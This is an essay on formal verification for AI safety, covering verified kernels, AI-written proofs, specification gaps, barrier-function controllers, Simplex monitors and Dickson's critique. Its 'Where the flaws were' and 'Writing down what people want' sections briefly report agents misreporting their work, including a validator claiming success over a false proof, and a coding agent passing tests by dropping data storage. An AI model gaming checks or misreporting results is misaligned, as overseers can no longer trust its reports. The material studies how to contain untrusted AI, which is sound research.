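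Only parts of the helicopter were verified. The engineers installed seL4 on its mission computer. seL4 is a verified operating-system kernel that divides a computer into compartments and controls what passes between them. They wrote much of the other critical code in languages that rule out memory errors, and they checked the overall design with contract tools such as AGREE. The camera software and the copy of Linux beneath it were unverified and ran in their own compartment. The proofs also assumed that the processor worked correctly, and proofs about software cannot prevent an enemy from jamming a radio.

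In 2015 the red team had six weeks and more access to the helicopter than a real attacker could expect. They started with control of the camera's compartment, as if they had already hacked it, and tried to reach the flight controls, but they never got out of the compartment.

This is good evidence that a verified kernel can confine untrusted software, since the same vehicles had been easy to attack before. A container for an AI would have to do the same. The result is weaker evidence that the software had no exploitable bugs, because a few people searching for six weeks without AI tools may have missed some.

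### What proofs cost before AI

Verifying seL4 took far longer than writing it. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports about 20 person-years for the proof and 2.2 for the kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. ARIA's funding call cites the same total of 9,300 lines but gives 27 person-years, which is probably a little high. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, both give a total of 25. That total already includes the kernel's two years, and adding them again would produce 27.

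The line count also overstates what was proved. According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the machine. By the paper's totals, each line of C required about half a working day and 23 lines of proof. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries, so Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take six person-years.

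The team found 144 defects in the C code while proving it correct, whereas testing and everyday use had found 16. NICTA's slides also list about 150 bugs in the design and another 150 in the specification, so the specification had roughly as many mistakes as the code. The team found the specification's mistakes because the proof required it to agree with the code. If both had left out the same requirement, the proof would still have succeeded.

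Changing the kernel could also take a lot of work. Adding a single-use token for replying to a message affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on, and re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. A simpler change, which combined several existing operations into one, took less than a week.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the unverified code all worked. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code does what the C code does. The blog microkerneldude explains that even a sabotaged compiler can no longer undermine the kernel's guarantees unnoticed. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds a proof that the kernel enforces its access rules.

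Other researchers verified the compiler itself. CompCert, which dates from 2005, turns C programs into machine-level code, with a proof that the result behaves like the original. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. They run to roughly 100,000 lines and took about six person-years. The guarantee covers only programs whose behaviour the C language defines, and it assumes that the separate tools that turn CompCert's output into a finished program are correct.

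Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert against ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They found more than 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed these, the researchers found no further case of CompCert producing wrong code in about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had such bugs in its middle stages, which are verified in CompCert. This is a better comparison than the helicopter test because the verified and unverified compilers were tested on the same programs.

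### What AI has done to the cost

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025) was the first large measurement of vericoding, in which an AI writes code and its proof together. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and gave them to off-the-shelf models, which solved 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver handles many small proof steps, while in Lean the AI must supply more of the proof itself. The problems also differed between languages, so the percentages don't measure the languages alone. On an older Dafny test, where the AI only had to add proofs to existing code, the best score had already risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

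Those figures are out of date, and the tasks were small. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) showed that Claude Code, a general programming tool, could prove whole lemmas about software better than systems built specifically for proofs. By August, *Vero* (2026) was testing whether agents could build entire verified code repositories, though results from real systems are more informative.

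One of these can be compared with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system from MIT that was not designed for verification and has a kernel of 6,657 lines. It runs on several processor cores at once, which the 2009 seL4 proof avoided because programs running at the same time can interfere with each other in so many ways. Agents running Claude wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days, including the time to build the framework.

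Their main theorem limits what may appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only those words or one of a stated set of errors, such as an out-of-memory error. This holds no matter how the cores' actions interleave or when the power fails. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled system, so it doesn't rely on the compiler.

But a system that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich run xv6 and check that it responds. They have not proved that every program keeps making progress, or that information can't leak from one program to another. The lack of a proof against leaks would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to use such a kernel to contain an AI.

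Even if both authors did nothing else for 102 days, they spent about 15 minutes per line of code, roughly a sixteenth of the half day per line that seL4 took. The comparison is crude because the two theorems differ, the figure leaves out the cost of running the agents, and few people know as much about kernels as Kaashoek and Zeldovich. They planned the framework in detail, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts about three times the length of the paper. Still, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about a set of small verified security programs, reports a similar saving of 20 to 40 times.

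Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers far more code but proves less about it. Developers of open-source libraries had already written small test programs that let fuzzers feed random data to the libraries. Anthropic and the company Theorem turned these tests into specifications requiring the program to finish without crashing or misusing memory on every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 such tests across 123 libraries. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

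The specifications took little work to write because they only ruled out crashes, which every library should avoid. A library that returned only wrong answers would still meet them as long as it didn't crash.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proved harder properties, concerning the security of the machine code of libsignal, the library behind Signal's encryption. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Tegmark's foundation and the Lean FRO had set researchers the same target in Signal Shot. The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

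DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof that nobody has to read. But people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, three times the length of seL4's C code. So an audit can be a substantial job even when AI writes all the proofs.

Proofs about compiled programs now exist for everyday computers as well. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one program on an x86 processor. Leip calls this proof "end to end", but it covers only the period from the program's start to its exit. Maximalists want a guarantee that also covers the program's effects on the world.

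### Mathematics with cheap proofs

Mathematics from late 2026 offers even stronger evidence that writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic reports that Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days of largely independent work, producing 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. But checking a proof can take a very large computer. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who examined the result, recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

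Producing a large formal proof doesn't have to take a laboratory's resources. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026), a computer scientist describes asking Claude to formalise a new result in financial mathematics, a field he says he is "quite clueless" about. He used a personal subscription and mostly told Claude to keep going. Three weeks later he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines.

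People now have to worry about whether a machine-checked proof proves the right statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found about 38 whose code never states the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. But for roughly one theorem in eight, anyone who checked only that the code passed Lean's checker would have wrongly concluded that the paper's main result had been verified.

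Sometimes reading the statement is a large task. The company Axiom's AI proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. Understanding the Lean statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. A mistake in a definition would probably have made the statement false, and so impossible to prove.

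Safety specifications lack this protection. The usual mistake is to leave something out, which makes the statement weaker and so easier to prove. For instance, a prover would have no trouble with a specification that doesn't exclude poisons.

### Where the flaws were

When verified software fails, the fault usually lies just outside the proved part. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network or the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The two lean-zip bugs were also outside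 the proved code.

An incomplete specification left Wi-Fi open to attack despite a proof. Researchers had proved that the handshake in WPA2, the protocol that protected most wireless networks, kept its encryption key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol by making devices install the same key twice. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, which let an attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The attack didn't contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret. The specification had omitted the requirement that a device install each key only once.

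AI-written proofs have the same weakness. The company Succinct used Claude to verify VEIL, its own cryptographic system. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the trusted definitions weakened one theorem, though Claude went on to prove the stronger version claimed in the accompanying paper. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the statements. The Ethereum Foundation has described gaps in the verification of another Succinct product, SP1, including some found only recently. The foundation asks security specialists to explain more clearly what their proofs cover.

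Agents can also be wrong about whether they have finished. In the project behind *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Claude models wrote about 87,000 lines of Rust for three proof checkers, and about 45,000 lines of proof and supporting definitions. One checker passed verification, but the code that printed its verdict could print the wrong one. A validator reported complete success even though its rules allowed a false proof. Another time, an agent found no differences between two sets of files because it had the file names wrong and had compared nothing. The agent noticed that mistake itself, but in the other two cases its own checks had passed, and only independent review and tests that it couldn't influence revealed the faults.

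The hardware description can also contain errors. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in the kernel, one in the official model of the RISC-V processor, and one in a tool that translates that model into Lean.

False proofs that get past a checker are much rarer. The Lean kernel bug of July 2026 shows that they are possible, but developers repaired it.

### Writing down what people want

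A crash is a fault in any program, but most faults depend on what the program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing crashes. For example, Lorica's *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) mentions a coding agent that passed every test after making a database six times faster by no longer storing the data.

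A proof would have caught this if somebody had written down that a database must keep its data. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap" and argues that closing it is now the central problem. For example, a user who asks for duplicates to be removed from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. An AI could write either program and prove that it meets its specification, but only the user knows which specification is right.

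Lahiri suggests checking a specification against examples before anyone writes the code. A sound specification accepts right answers, and a complete one rejects wrong ones. He describes an AI-written specification for a program that lists the elements two lists have in common. The specification, which expert reviewers had rated "strong", required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats.

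Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the right answer is 2, 3. The specification accepts it. Now spoil the answer in four ways:

- 2, 3, 4 fails, because 4 isn't in the first list.
- 2, 2, 3 fails, because 2 appears twice.
- 2 alone passes, although 3 is missing.
- An empty list passes as well.

The specification rejects two of the four wrong answers, so it scores 50% for completeness on this example. Adding a requirement that every shared element must appear in the result raises the score to 100%. An automated version of this test found the omission, which the experts had missed.

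Somebody still has to supply the right answers. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, has an AI write several versions of a program, finds inputs for which the versions give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small, and it used short programs whose correct output the developers could recognise at a glance.

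AI can also propose specifications by itself, with mixed results. In one experiment that Lahiri cites, conditions written by a language model caught only one in eight real bugs from large Java projects, though newer models would presumably do better.

Verification is easier in fields where experts have already agreed what the code should do. The system 3DGen turned the published descriptions of 20 network formats into verified programs for reading them. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes checking new encryption code against official standards, with agents writing some of the proofs. But specialists argue for years to produce a standard, and most software has nothing like one.

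Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with these tasks, which gives them an interest in the claim, but the xv6 project supports it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need to read the proofs, and spent much of their effort on the framework and the specifications.

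### What a general guarantee would inherit

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that cheap proofs would change the economics of verification, and they have done so for software. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people used to ask how to prove something and now ask what they can prove about it. Incrementalists can reasonably claim this as a success, though much of the new work proves only that programs don't crash.

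Maximalists also gain from AI that writes proofs. The AI that proves theorems about kernels could also search for proofs about a power grid, as Dalrymple's gatekeeper requires. World models need probability and continuous quantities as well as computer code, but AI can already write long proofs in probability theory, as Traytel's result shows. The same proof checkers work for these proofs, because they don't depend on what a theorem is about. The Lean FRO lists several independent checkers for Lean.

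Reducing the labor of proof saves more on projects where proof is a larger share of the work. Klein and colleagues spent about four person-months writing seL4's top-level specification and 20 person-years on the proof, or about 60 times as much labor. Finding mistakes added to the work on the specification, but proof still took most of the effort, so making proofs easier to produce would greatly reduce the total work for a project like seL4.

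A general guarantee would probably involve a different split of effort between modelling and proof. Suppose, for illustration, that modelling the world and defining harm took 100 person-years, and proving an AI safe took another 100. If AI cut the proof work by a factor of 30, the total would fall from 200 person-years to about 103. If the modelling and definition took 1,000 person-years instead, the same reduction in proof work would lower the total by less than 9%. If nobody can define harm precisely, reducing the proof work would not help.

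The gains carry over unevenly, even within one project. DeepMind's work on Signal includes 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Among them is a description of the processor, which can be reused in a proof about any program for the same kind of chip, including the software that contains an AI. The definition of forward secrecy, also in those lines, will be useful to people who build other messaging apps.

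## Verified controllers for physical machines

If the incrementalists' path leads from software to the physical world, verified controllers are the next step. A controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors and sends it commands, often many times a second, so a proof about one depends on the road and the weather as well as the code. Engineers can describe a processor exactly because they built it to match the description, but they can't describe the weather or the surface of a road as exactly.

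### A car that can always stop

A car with speed v and deceleration b stops in v²/(2b) metres. The car with the emergency brake is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop.

To prove that the car never hits the obstacle, engineers can use a barrier function. This is a number, calculated from the machine's state, that is negative in every dangerous state. If it starts at zero or above and the controller can always keep it there, the machine never reaches a dangerous state. With d for the distance to the obstacle, a barrier function for the car is

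h = d − v²/(2b)

The quantity h is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. During full braking, d and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. A car that starts braking fully with h at zero or above therefore stops in time, whatever its speed, and the proof doesn't have to trace individual journeys.

Real controllers act at intervals. Suppose this one makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and may accelerate at 2 m/s² in between. During one interval of acceleration, the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, and from that speed it needs 40.8 metres to stop. So the controller may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away. If the obstacle is 45 metres away, the controller may accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car is 42.99 metres from the obstacle and moving faster, so the same rule now requires 43.6 metres.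 The controller must brake, and the car stops with about 2.2 metres to spare. An unverified AI could make every other driving decision without affecting the proof.

On ice the brakes might slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², which would increase the required distance from 42.8 metres to 83.6. A car that accelerated when it was 42.8 metres from the obstacle and then braked would hit it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The theorem about dry roads would still be true, but it would not rule out this collision. Engineers could assume icy brakes everywhere, a sound overapproximation, but the car would then have to keep nearly twice the distance in good weather too.

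Designers usually prefer a controller that intervenes gradually. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) give the standard condition in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. In every safe state, some command within the machine's limits must keep the barrier function from falling faster than a permitted rate, which shrinks to zero as the function does. If the function's value is h metres and it may fall by at most h metres a second, a car doing 20 m/s may hold its speed at 60 metres from the obstacle, must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 metres, and must brake fully at 40. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes uses of the same idea in cars and in a robot walking across stepping stones.

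### Following every path at once

Reachability analysis is another way to prove that a machine stays out of danger. The verifier starts from all the states the machine might be in, calculates a set containing every state it could reach one step later, and repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe for the steps the calculation covers.

Suppose a car's sensors show that it is 99 to 101 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 19.5 to 20.5 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 4 to 6 m/s². After one second of braking it is between 80.5 and 84.5 metres away, and after two seconds between 66 and 74, so the uncertainty in its distance has grown from 2 metres to 8.

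Verifiers also simplify the shapes of the sets to keep the calculation manageable, which adds states the machine can't reach. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses flat-sided shapes of this kind for a drone with six state variables, flown by a small neural network. For a larger network that plans routes, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) found that the calculated set grew without limit although the planned paths stayed bounded. A verifier would have to reject that planner even if it were safe.

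### Certificates that an AI can find

Anyone who knows some mechanics can write down h for a braking car. For most machines, nobody knows a suitable formula, and finding one takes creativity. Checking a formula is more routine, so here too people can use an AI they don't trust to propose one.

In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose the certificate, which may be a barrier function or a Lyapunov function. In one problem, a system with two state variables, x and y, starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). Its equations of motion include a cosine and a cube. The model proposed a control rule and the barrier function 1 − x² − y², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it.

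Four facts make this a proof of safety:

- The control rule never asks for a command beyond the machine's limits.
- Every starting point lies inside the circle.
- The forbidden disc lies outside it, since its nearest point is 1.83 from the origin.
- Everywhere on the circle the barrier function is rising, so the system can only move inwards.

Automatic solvers confirmed the first three. The fourth involves the cosine, and the solver stopped after 30 seconds without a result. An AI then wrote a Lean proof that the function rises at a rate of at least 0.3 all the way round, and Lean accepted it on the third attempt. The method verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems.

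Most of this research still deals with small systems. Only seven of the 80 distinct systems that Cao and colleagues took from earlier papers had five or more state variables. They added 18 more systems because they thought researchers had been choosing test problems to suit their own solvers.

A certificate can also be a neural network trained on a sample of states, but training doesn't guarantee that it's valid for states outside that sample. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* tested an unverified learned barrier function, and only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

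Verifying such a network can also be hard. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hyperlyve* that checking a common type of neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The description "hard to find, easy to check" therefore fits Cao and colleagues' circle but not every certificate an AI might produce.

Wind and sensor noise are random, so for many machines a proof can only put an upper bound on the probability of an accident. The certificate is then a number that is never negative and whose average never rises. Suppose it starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every dangerous state. If the machine had more than a 1% chance of reaching danger, the average would have to exceed 1, so the chance is at most 1%. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) trains networks to act as such certificates, for example for a pendulum with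 a neural controller. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, 2023) combines certificates across the parts of a task in a simulated set of nine rooms. These are the probability bounds that GS AI calls for, but the systems are tiny. The verification tests in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) go up to five dimensions.

### How large the machines are

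Yarbrough and colleagues certified a robot arm with two joints, whose state is two angles and two speeds. Its controller is a neural network with four layers of 64 neurons. The certificate shows that the arm settles at its resting position, and it covers angles up to 22.5 degrees either side of that position. Finding and proving it took 53 minutes. Checking the finished certificate took 143 seconds. The verifiers that placed first and second in a 2026 competition both failed to check it within an hour.

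The same tool needed only 77 seconds for a ten-variable model of a disease spreading through a network, a system with no neural controller, so the number of variables isn't the only thing that makes a system hard to verify. The size of the neural network isn't a reliable guide either. Vertovec and colleagues verified a barrier function with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, but one with two layers of 64, for a different system, took 36 minutes and required examining three million separate regions.

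*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) presents a neural network controller, with two layers of 32 neurons, that flies a simulated drone with ten state variables. The proof shows that different flight paths draw closer together throughout a stated region, which keeps the drone near its planned route. Some simulated flights left the region, and the controller brought them back, but the proof does not guarantee this recovery.

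Other recent work is smaller in scale. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026), Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained a controller and its certificate together for a pendulum and for a vehicle-like system that follows a path. Training both from scratch often fails, so they first had the network imitate a conventional controller.

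Much of the difficulty comes from how quickly the work grows with the number of variables. If a verifier divides the range of each variable into ten, four variables give 10,000 boxes to check and ten variables give 10 billion. Good verifiers divide only where they need to, but according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the computation required still grows rapidly and can become intractable. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and physics of real autonomous machines. Barrett also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so this assessment comes partly from an advocate of provably safe AI.

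### Keeping aircraft apart

Aviation has some of the most developed proofs about controllers. ACAS X, a system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, issues advisories telling pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes the form of ACAS X's safety theorem. An advisory is safe if following it alone for the rest of the encounter would keep the aircraft apart. If the first advisory is safe and the system only changes to other safe advisories, the aircraft never collide, however long the encounter lasts.

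The theorem depends on assumptions about the pilot, such as reaction time. Suppose the aircraft will meet in 20 seconds and one of them must climb 30 metres to clear the other. At 8 metres a second, a pilot who reacts after 5 seconds climbs 120 metres, but one who reacts after 17 seconds climbs only 24. The other aircraft's pilot may also respond, and both may turn the same way. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game between two players who may unintentionally get in each other's way.

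A theorem about safe advisories protects an aircraft only if the installed system gives safe advisories. This is harder to establish for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which engineers later compressed into neural networks. The network that Yarbrough and colleagues analysed has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. In eight seconds, their tool divided the network's input space into 39,835 regions, within each of which the network is a linear function. This makes the network easier to study, but it doesn't prove that aircraft using it stay apart. Researchers have proved what such networks advise in particular situations, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that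 these results don't imply that a whole flight is free of collisions.

### Guarding a controller that nobody has verified

Mehmood and colleagues leave the networks unverified and check their commands during the flight. They build on the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody trusts, a simpler backup controller that somebody has verified, and a monitor that switches to the backup before it is too late. Their black-box version removes the need to verify the backup. At each step it works like this:

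1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards.
3. The monitor uses a model of the machine to check that the whole plan is safe, and that repeating its last command forever would be safe too.
4. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

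The proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. This holds even if both controllers are wrong or malicious, as long as the monitor and the model are right. Dalrymple's gatekeeper divides the work in the same way, but it would prove a controller safe from every starting condition before deployment. The Simplex monitor has the much smaller task of checking one plan from one state.

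This lets the method handle much larger systems. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle from all sides. Each has 16 state variables, so the system has 240. The backup controller was the ACAS Xu networks, which were designed for only two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, all 15 stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, against a required 1,500.

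Half a foot is a thin margin, and the monitor calculated it by simulating a single predicted future with no wind or sensor errors. A near-collision means coming within 500 feet, so the aircraft had some room for error, but nobody proved how much. In a separate test with seven simple robots, the monitor allowed for uncertainty, and each check took about two milliseconds. Checks need to be fast because a late one takes control away from the advanced controller. At the reported speed, simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, one aircraft at a time, would take about 16 seconds on the laptop, but the system has to choose a strategy every two seconds.

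*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines the Simplex design with assume-guarantee reasoning, so that each part of a larger machine can have its own monitor.

### A real F-16

In September 2024 a related design flew on a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, Guardrails, which acts as a filter between the pilot and the controls. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft made a level 180-degree turn from its current state. If the turn would stay well within every limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the predicted margin shrinks, Guardrails blends in more of the turn, until at zero margin it has full control.

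The limits included an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, a boundary the aircraft was not to cross, and a load on the pilot of 0.2 to 4 g. Over five flights and 14 tests, the pilot tried to break these limits. The aircraft never crossed the boundary or left the altitude range, but the measured load exceeded its limits several times by a fraction of a g.

Singletary and colleagues attribute the excess load to simplifications in their model, which has eight state variables, treats the aircraft as a point, ignores the wind, and assumes that the load responds to commands more simply than it really does. They had chosen to limit the commands and rely on the model for the rest, so the load could exceed its limit while the theorem about the model still held. A wider margin would have prevented this but restricted the pilot more.

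Even so, the F-16 tests are good evidence for the incrementalists. A pilot trying hard to cause a violation is a reasonable stand-in for an untrusted AI, and the proof does not depend on the pilot's intentions. The tests also support Ammann's view that the method can be reused with different models. The team had earlier used Guardrails to stop a small drone flying at more than 100 km/h at an invisible fence. For the F-16, they kept the mathematics but wrote a new model and escape manoeuvre.

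### From machines to supply chains

Dalrymple wanted his programme at ARIA to take guarantees beyond single machines. It invited applications from teams that would use a gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. One first-phase team, SAILS, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their work, and identified the most promising uses for AI with safety guarantees. The team is now working with companies to build and test some of these uses.

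These results are useful but early. In its account of SAILS, ARIA mentions models and applications but no controller with a proof or a bound on the chance that a delivery fails. ARIA let the first-phase projects finish but cancelled the second phase that Dalrymple had planned.

The task changes outside engineering. Mehmood and colleagues could take the physics of an F-16 from a textbook, but SAILS had to interview the people who run a medicine supply chain because no textbook has its equations. Their answers can describe what usually happens in a shortage, but a sound overapproximation must also include anything else a frightened buyer might do.

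### The distance to a general AI

The obstacle researchers measure is the number of state variables, which may be the easiest to overcome. Proofs that cover a whole region of states have reached about ten variables with small neural controllers, and checks of one plan at a time have reached 240. Better methods and faster computers should raise both numbers. But in all these systems, someone listed every variable before the proof began. Guardrails' model has eight, and nothing the pilot does can add a ninth. An AI with internet access can write a program, open a bank account or hire someone, and each of these adds something that wasn't in the model.

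People are harder to model. The ACAS X proof reduces the pilot to a few assumptions, while Guardrails allows any stick input. Guardrails can do this because the pilot's commands must pass through a filter before they move the aircraft. A chatbot's readers act without such a filter. A model that allowed every possible human response would include a reader who follows a bread recipe and poisons the loaf, so no answer would pass verification.

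These designs also depend on having a safe fallback. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and an F-16 can turn round. Operators can switch off a general AI, but that won't take back an email it has already sent or a design somebody has already copied.

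## Whether the world outside the machine can be modelled and specified

Nobody can list in advance everything a general AI might affect, although engineers did this for the F-16. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not, in the near term, give strong guarantees against the major AI threats, mainly because nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough.

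Verifying a grid controller is practice for providing a general guarantee if he is wrong. But if he is right, AI could make proofs effortless without bringing that guarantee any closer.

### Dickson's five arguments

Dickson first distinguishes a program from the machine that runs it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out bugs in the code, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

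He also thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. For example, the developer of a chatbot that might spread misinformation doesn't know whose mind to model, because the chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger. Writing the specification is no easier, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when posted out of context.

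Even a perfect model needs data about the state it starts from. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, the data for a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives and would describe only one person at one moment.

Dickson's fourth argument is that AI's help would probably come too late. He accepted that AI would help people find proofs, but in 2024 he saw no sign that it would soon produce usable models of physics or biology. He thought human-level AI would only add more experts to problems that experts have worked on for decades. He therefore expected decisive help to come only from superintelligence, if at all, and by then it would be too late to matter for safety. AI has since written enormous proofs, which support his view that it would help with proofs but don't test his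 doubts about models.

Finally, someone relying on a proof about a machine must know that the machine matches it, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing faults. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot check this. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continuous, intrusive inspections. Ammann replies that cryptographic hardware could tie a certificate to a particular system. That would replace many inspections, but somebody would still have to trust or inspect the hardware.

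In a comment replying to Dickson's post, Omohundro gave the example of bridges. The world has about five million of them, and people cross them confidently, and with good reason, although nobody has simulated their atoms. Engineers rely on design rules, tables of material properties and knowledge of where their models apply. Omohundro wants them to write these rules in Lean, so that anyone could check a proof that a new design follows the rules.

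One commenter objected that the rules for designing bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to fall could look for a design that met every rule and still had a fatal fault. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and said this was why people needed better models and proofs against stated kinds of attack.

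Another exchange concerned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. Such a proof is impossible at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro replied that engineers can't prevent every failure, but they can put a limit on its probability and on the damage. That is a reasonable aim, though the limit on the probability depends on which failures the engineers include in the model.

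### A program that breaks nothing elsewhere

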